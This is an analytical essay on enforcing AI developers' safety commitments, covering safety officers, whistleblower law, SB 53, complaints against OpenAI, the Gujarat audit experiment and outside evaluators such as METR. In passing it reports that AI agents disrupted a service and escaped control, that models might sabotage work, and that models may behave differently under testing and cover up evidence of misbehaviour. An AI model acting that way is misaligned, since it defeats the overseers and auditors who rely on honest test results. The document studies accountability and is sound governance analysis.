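Some developers put a named officer in charge of keeping their safety promises, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is responsible. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and releasing models and must tell the board about serious breaches.

Anthropic gave the post that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can object to a launch without the career worries that Ali and colleagues' interviewees had. But he also has a large stake in the company's success. A junior officer would have less to lose from a delay but be easier to ignore, so it isn't obvious which kind of person a company should choose.

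OpenAI relies more on a committee, its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The leaders decide and can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's experts want OpenAI to remove this power to override.

Overriding a safety committee isn't always wrong, since a group that only considers risks may be too cautious. But outsiders can't judge the committee by how often the company's leaders overrule it. If members expect to lose an argument, they may soften their advice to keep their influence, and the company will then appear to always follow its safety experts.

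It is unclear who at Google DeepMind has final authority over safety decisions. Its February 2025 framework named three councils that might review the response to a dangerous capability. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. When several committees share a responsibility, each can let a doubtful case through because it assumes another would have objected.

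On paper, a board committee has authority over the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has had the power to delay a release since September 2024. But directors get most of their information from managers, so they can't act on a warning if no one outside the engineering team hears it.

Formal power may also be weaker than it seems. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of breaking a particular safety promise. Still, directors who want to stop a very profitable launch now know that a board can lose such a fight.

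The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+ for governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, so the grades provide fairly little information about officers and boards. A better test would be a list of the times a safety officer or committee advised against a release and what the company did next, but developers don't generally publish one.

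These arrangements may work best for safety work that managers have merely neglected. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents at chemical plants, but it didn't reduce pollution. An officer inside an AI company can probably make sure a test takes place, but getting the company to give up months of revenue because of the result is much harder when everyone involved works for the same chief executive.

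### Whistleblowers and silence

An employee who can't persuade the officer or the committee may try to go around them. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Anonymity is hard to guarantee. If only four people ran a test, for example, their manager can probably guess which of them complained.

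Some current and former employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company, often in return for money. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. It dropped the threat after press reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy that such agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

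A small change in employees' willingness to talk can affect whether a company keeps its promise. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped a promised test, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a non-disparagement agreement that doesn't mention safety tests cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the combined chance falls to about 5%. In the repeated game described earlier, with its original payoffs, a rival had to detect about 6% of violations for the promise to hold, so the agreement would make cheating worthwhile.

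The law offered these employees little help while safety promises were voluntary. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a promise made at a summit usually isn't illegal. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) changed this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report.

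An engineer on another team who finds the same problem doesn't get this specific protection, though California's general whistleblower law may help now that breaking a framework is illegal. That matters because staff outside the safety team may find the evidence, as OpenAI's security staff did when they repaired the service the company's agents had disrupted.

### When a regulator is watching

A regulator can influence a company's promises without auditing them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied this among American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Since the mid-1990s the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. A company that uses this scheme in effect promises the agency that it will police itself.

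Short and Toffel judged whether plants had followed through on that promise by checking whether their compliance with environmental rules improved, rather than treating the promise itself as evidence. This comes closer to measuring the effect of endorsement than a count of promises would, although plants chose for themselves whether to join.

Companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

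Surveillance helped and threats didn't, even though surveillance is only frightening if a penalty might follow. One explanation is that the two affect different decisions. An explicit threat leads some companies to make promises they otherwise wouldn't, and many of them will do only enough to make the threat go away. Surveillance continues after the promise, when a manager has to decide whether to spend money on keeping it. Threats may also weaken a manager's sense that policing the plant is the company's own responsibility.

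Short and Toffel's comparison can't fully separate these explanations. Regulators presumably threatened plants they already distrusted, so some plants that promised under threat might have failed anyway.

The finding about competitors is especially relevant to AI because a developer in an assurance game keeps its promise if it thinks its rivals will keep theirs, and an inspector who visits every company gives it a reason to think so. The finding about poor compliers suggests that voluntary promises have the least effect on the companies that most need to change, much as Responsible Care attracted dirtier chemical companies without making them cleaner.

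Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. The plants they studied already had inspectors and legal limits on pollution. AI developers that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had no comparable inspectors or legal limits, so the study is a reason to expect less from those commitments.

### Laws that bind a company to its own words

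California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models, protect their systems and govern themselves internally. Developers decide most of what the framework says, but they must follow it and, the law firm ZwillGen notes, review it every year.

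A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the incident must involve conduct such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. No reported agent incident in 2026 came close to that scale. But a developer can break the law by not following its own framework, even if no disaster results.

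SB 53 covers disclosure as well as conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that the report a developer publishes with a model must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments done under its framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A developer that skips a promised test breaks its duty to follow the framework, and one that runs a careless test but calls it thorough may break the ban on misleading statements.

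Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. The California State Assembly's analysis lists an exemption for company statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. It also records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the final law doesn't.

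California can therefore penalize developers but does little to monitor them. Large developers must send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, but they write these assessments themselves. The attorney general has to rely largely on published documents, whistleblowers and campaigners to learn of problems. In Short and Toffel's study, companies kept their promises when regulators were watching closely.

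SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to break a promise, but the developer can still change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge, and nothing in the law prevented this.

Older laws against deception can also give a promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against statements, including voluntary promises, that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

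As that case suggests, the FTC usually has to get an order first and can seek a fine only if the company breaks it. Deception law also fits some promises better than others. A system card that claims a test took place is a statement of fact, and customers may well rely on it. A pledge to governments at a summit is harder to treat as a statement to customers, and a company that in 2024 meant to keep its pledge can say it didn't mislead anyone.

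American states have similar laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users (Fortune, 2026). The complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with the harms that followed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If a court accepts that approach, a company's safety promises could become evidence against it even where no law required it to make them.

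The European Union relies less on voluntary promises. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. Signatories also agree to send their frameworks and a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

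| Law | What binds the developer | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its own published framework | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| The FTC Act | Its statements to customers | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| The EU's AI Act | Duties in the law, which signatories can meet by following the Code | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

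A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined at most $300 million in Europe. California's largest penalty for one violation is less than a millionth of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, so the embarrassment of being the first developer to break the law there probably matters more than the penalty.

A European duty also continues to apply when a company changes its policy. A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework still has to convince the AI Office that it is managing the risk. But the developer proposes its own thresholds, so it has a lot of discretion over what counts as an acceptable risk.

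### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 was about a month old when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without extra safeguards. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "High" level for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

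OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" about this and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no sign of such autonomy.

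The Midas Project answered that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker model already had the world's best scores on tests of it. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it originally meant. But it settled the meaning of its own rule on launch day, in a way that allowed the launch, and used its own committee's judgement as evidence that the model qualified. A rule that a company can interpret like this doesn't restrict it much. An outside body with the power to decide what the rule meant would have made a bigger difference here than another test.

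The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier had its own safeguards.

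OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project pointed out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control. The omission looked especially bad because OpenAI had repeatedly lost control of its agents that summer.

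OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular regulations. This response doesn't explain where the tiers were.

OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case it followed its framework. It would still have to explain why its published reports left them out, since SB 53 requires developers to publish the catastrophic risk assessments they make under their frameworks. This makes the September complaint stronger than the February one. Anyone can check whether a system card includes a tier, while the February complaint depends on how to read an unclear sentence.

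Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty by mid-November 2026. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI for information. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

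In his November lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes no claim under SB 53. The older law may suit the case better, since Bonta's complaint is about tests he considers reckless, and he doesn't have to show that they broke a rule OpenAI wrote for itself.

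If so, SB 53 has clear limits. A framework binds a company only on the dangers and safeguards it includes, and the Hugging Face breach involved failures that OpenAI hadn't thought important enough to act on. Months after the breach, the state had to ask OpenAI what went wrong, and Bonta's office said the company hadn't answered its detailed questions. This isn't the kind of surveillance that Short and Toffel found effective.

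### Do such laws reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises to give outside testers 30 days with every new model, and gives them 20. Its rival promises "appropriate" testing and gives them two days. Under a law like SB 53, the first developer has broken the law, but its rival probably hasn't. That gives both companies a reason to promise only "appropriate" testing next time.

The complaints against OpenAI give this objection some support. Unclear wording gave the company a defence in February, but in September it was in trouble because it had published four specific categories and three tiers. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also helps a vague company, since a loose description of its own compliance is easier to defend as reasonable.

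Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as setting a low floor, because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary. The safest way for a developer to comply is to promise very little. Many of the White House commitments were already vague before the law existed, so this is less of a loss than it would be if developers had been making precise, ambitious promises.

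Frameworks haven't obviously become vaguer since SB 53 passed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who decides. OpenAI wrote its most specific promise, the risk tiers, after SB 53 took effect and the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law.

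OpenAI's document covers the same four dangers that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, and the Code asks signatories to define risk tiers. It seems likely that OpenAI wrote specific promises because of the Code and became legally bound to them under California's SB 53. The two laws make up for each other's weaknesses, since the Code pushes developers to make precise promises and SB 53 gives a second regulator a reason to check whether they keep them.

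This suggests that legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 already requires a developer to cover certain subjects, but it could also require measurable thresholds, a minimum testing period and the name of the person who can stop a release. A company would then gain less by being vague, because its rivals would have to be just as specific. OpenAI itself asked California in August to amend the law to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

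Courts could help by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to clarify its rule about autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer that faces a penalty for every honest ambiguity may publish as little as the law allows.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If the attorney general accepts ambiguity as a defence in these early cases, other developers will have good reason to keep their own frameworks ambiguous.

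## Which kinds of outside check change conduct?

California's attorney general learns about AI developers largely from documents they write themselves. An independent auditor could tell him much more, but an auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment with factories in western India shows how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

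In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories, because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes the experiment, reports that factories, auditors and the regulator all said the audits were unreliable. They said this even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and could close a factory that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile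 factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for the audits of 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
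| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew how likely a repeat visit was, but not when one would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

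Near the end of that year, the engineers also visited some factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for small airborne particles, and most of their readings were just below it. The engineers found 59% of the factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

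The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where they worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

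About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues took their own pollution readings at the factories. Factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group. Much of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of breaking the rules.

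The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Factories slightly over the limit probably improved little because they had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

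### Why the new system worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money, and even one who is checked has a reason to be lenient if he or she needs the factory's business next year. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

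The bonus itself seems to have helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But all the auditors in that group got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed then might explain part of the jump.

Random checks can deter cheating even if they miss most of it. Suppose engineers repeat each of an auditor's visits with an independent probability of 20%. If the auditor invents figures on ten visits, the chance that engineers will repeat at least one of those visits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

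The checks also worked because the auditors measured pollution, so a second measurement could prove them wrong. An auditor who is too generous about a management system is much harder to catch. The auditors who certified chemical companies under Responsible Care mainly assessed management systems, and researchers found no discernible effect on emissions.

The experiment was limited to small and medium-sized factories in one state over two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a factory down. The results are still encouraging for anyone designing audits, because the researchers changed who hired the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, without having to find better people or pass stricter pollution limits.

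### The terms on which outsiders check AI developers

Outsiders with access to private information may check AI developers by testing a model before release, reviewing a company's claims about its risks, or working inside the company for long periods.

Pre-release testing is the most established kind of outside check. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use it. A developer's own staff assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may support either stage "where appropriate", and the developer largely decides when that is.

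Testers used to have very limited access to models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR's parent organisation, ARC, needed to experiment on the final version of GPT-4 and train it further to judge its dangerous abilities reliably. METR had also run informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but had no formal arrangement with any of them. By September 2026, METR was publishing a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Testing before release at least allows a bad result to delay a launch.

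A review of a company's claims can go deeper than a test of its model. In a 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public. But the reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and they thought their methods would not hold up against a developer that was trying to mislead them.

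METR can apparently criticise Anthropic without losing its access. In October 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether the relationship would continue if METR found, just before a profitable launch, that the risk was high.

An outsider could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but a company may have more than one. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. He says the compliance framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. If an auditor checks only the weaker document, a company can pass while breaking the stronger one.

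### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit, are the most ambitious arrangement so far. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that every leading developer give a team from an organisation such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

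In arguing for embedded evaluators, Amodei acknowledges the limits of disclosure. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

An evaluator with this much access could have found Anthropic's April breach in the company's test records months earlier. An evaluator who heard about the warning signs at OpenAI in May could have raised the alarm without worrying that it would hurt their chances of promotion.

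Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors represent an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR has no legal power over Anthropic, which invited the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed five elements for a law on advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of development. A law that stopped developers from dismissing their evaluators would address the weakness in the bank comparison.

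So far, evaluators' access seems to fall short of what was promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, Zvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but wrote that neither was giving them full employee-like access. He thinks this is because the companies have valuable secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. That is one commentator's judgement, but it is plausible, since no company gives even its own employees access to everything.

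The table compares these arrangements with the audits that six companies promised in the White House Accord.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Usually the developer | Varies; developers have given METR computing credits | The model and whatever else the developer shares | Depends on the terms; METR has published summaries | No |
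| METR's 2025 review for Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Its own review | No; the models were already in use |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | "Employee-like" access in principle, less in practice | They report incidents, but it is unclear to whom | Not among the powers Amodei describes |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Less than an employee, according to Zvi | Unclear | Unclear |
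| Auditor under the White House Accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not specified | Not specified; no duty to publish | Not specified |

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors under a system that produced many false reports. AI developers mostly choose and pay their assessors too, though some have given outsiders much better access. Better access helps an honest assessor find problems, but it does little to make an assessor who depends on the developer report them.

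### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is a single page of commitments, in which each of the six companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
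2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and outside auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no government agency supervises it. The National Law Review notes that it also leaves out auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. It doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that it passed its audit.

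These terms are formally weaker than Gujarat's old system, which certified auditors, gave them a standard report to fill in and threatened factories that didn't submit one. AI companies might still get better audits than the factories did, because their failures make headlines and an organisation like METR cares about its reputation for honesty. But the factories' auditors also had reputations to protect, and nearly a third of their readings were false.

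The auditor also has the narrow task of assessing whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system works as intended even if it is poorly designed.

On 3 December, government officials met the companies and set dates for some of these commitments, as Reuters reported.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
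|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, and the White House hadn't announced that any company had met one early. Some companies have a head start. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators. The companies largely decide for themselves whether these arrangements satisfy the accord, because nobody else has that job.

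The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because companies should hire their auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards that the auditors will presumably use. A good auditor could then help to set demanding standards, but might also be reluctant to criticise standards it had helped to write.

Clear dates should still help, as the Seoul deadline seems to have done. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify if the company names the auditor. But a company could meet every deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor on 31 December and holding one short board meeting in January, so outsiders will learn little about the quality of the checks from the dates alone.

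### Audits required by law

Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this with the more common state requirements to publish plans and report serious incidents (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal requirement stops a developer from cancelling its audits when they become inconvenient. It also stops a careful company's rivals from saving money by skipping audits.

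But Gujarat also required factories to buy audits, and many bought false reports. Whether the Illinois requirement changes what developers do will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors, whether anyone repeats their work, and what happens after a bad report.

New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could exclude incompetent firms, but certification alone isn't enough to keep auditors honest, as the Gujarat study showed, where every auditor had a certificate.

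Federal law could replace these state rules before Illinois's audits begin. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. Calvin criticised Anthropic for sharing with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under such a law, Illinois could keep its audits even if the federal requirements were weaker.

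### Can anyone audit an AI developer properly?

Gujarat's engineers could measure a pollutant and compare it with a legal limit, but AI testers have no equally settled way to determine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. There is also no agreement on how dangerous a result has to be before a company should hold a model back.

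Unlike a factory, an AI model may itself behave differently when it is being tested. METR's reviewers thought the techniques in Anthropic's sabotage report would become insufficient as models got better at undermining tests and safeguards. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. An auditor who relies on a developer's records may therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with them.

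These are good reasons to distrust an auditor who declares a model safe, but weaker reasons to avoid audits altogether, because many promises concern things an auditor can already check. An auditor can use emails, computer logs and interviews to find out whether the company ran the test it promised, whether the testers had the final version of the model and for how many days, and whether anyone on the safety team objected. This is possible even if nobody knows how to measure the model's most dangerous abilities. An audit of this kind would still miss design flaws in a test that the company ran as promised.

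In one respect, AI tests should be easier to repeat than pollution readings. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and an engineer may get different readings even if both are honest. An AI developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests on it. The developer wouldn't know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them properly.

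### Dependence on clients

An AI auditor may depend on its clients even more than a pollution auditor does. Gujarat had hundreds of factories that needed audits, so a strict auditor could lose one client and find another. If an AI auditor's only potential clients were the six signatories of the accord, losing one would shrink its market by a sixth. An organisation like METR also needs access to new models for its own research, so a developer can pressure it even without paying it.

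Duflo and colleagues note that a market with few auditors can encourage honesty, because each auditor has a valuable reputation to protect. But they think recent American history, including the failures of credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis, shows that reputation isn't enough without government oversight. In every audit market they knew of at the time, companies hired their own auditors. AI developers do the same, but the practice being common is little reason to think it works well.

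The obvious remedy is to copy the Gujarat audit scheme. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. Few organisations currently have the skills to audit a leading developer, so the assignments would hardly be random at first. Even so, a developer that couldn't dismiss its auditor would have much less influence over the result.

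Antitrust law might prevent the companies from setting up such a fund by themselves. They have already agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have also sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government could run the fund without the antitrust risk.

Auditors would probably need to stay with one AI developer for more than a year, because its training systems are complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. But they also cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. This is a particular risk for embedded evaluators, who see the same colleagues every day. Gujarat limits an auditing firm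 to three years in a row at one factory, and a similar limit might suit AI audits.

### Secrets

Developers have a legitimate worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. Someone who evaluates several competing companies could carry a valuable training method from one to another, even by accident. An evaluator may also be easier to steal from than a developer. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, including one in which attackers had stolen a key for using AI models. The damage was limited because the key worked only for public models, but an organisation embedded in several developers would be a much more attractive target.

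How much an outside check threatens trade secrets depends on what the evaluator is checking. To find out whether a company ran a promised test, an evaluator needs test records and interviews with staff, but usually not the details of how the company trained the model. A developer that cites trade secrets as a reason to withhold its incident records therefore has a weak case. The concern is more serious for Amodei's proposal that evaluators assess training itself, because many of the most valuable secrets are about training.

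Companies can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by having evaluators work on company premises and computers, and by limiting what they take away. Evaluators could also be allowed to publish their conclusions without revealing the company's methods. But a company that can delete anything it calls confidential can also delete criticism, so someone else should settle disputes about what counts as a secret.

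### When audits become a formality

Gujarat's regulator reviewed audit reports mainly as a formality because it didn't believe them. Factories went to court to end the audits, arguing in part that the regulator never followed up on them. Everyone involved had a reason to put as little effort into the reports as possible.

AI audits could also fail to change conduct. Zvi notes that the main developers already test their models and let third parties test them, but he doubts that either these tests or the audits will constrain developers. He also thinks a company that wanted to could easily meet a requirement to publish risk reports without being candid.

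The White House Accord offers little protection against a board that knowingly releases a model with a serious problem. An honest auditor may tell the directors about the problem, but they can release the model anyway without having to tell anyone outside the company. The audit could still be useful if the directors didn't know about the problem, as may often happen in a large company. If they did know and the launch was worth billions, the auditor's report would probably change very little.

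Requiring the auditor to send the report to a regulator as well would change that decision, provided the regulator was willing to act on it. The regulator would also need to respond to ordinary breaches as well as extreme ones. In Gujarat, factories only slightly over the pollution limit rarely faced serious penalties and kept polluting about as much as before.
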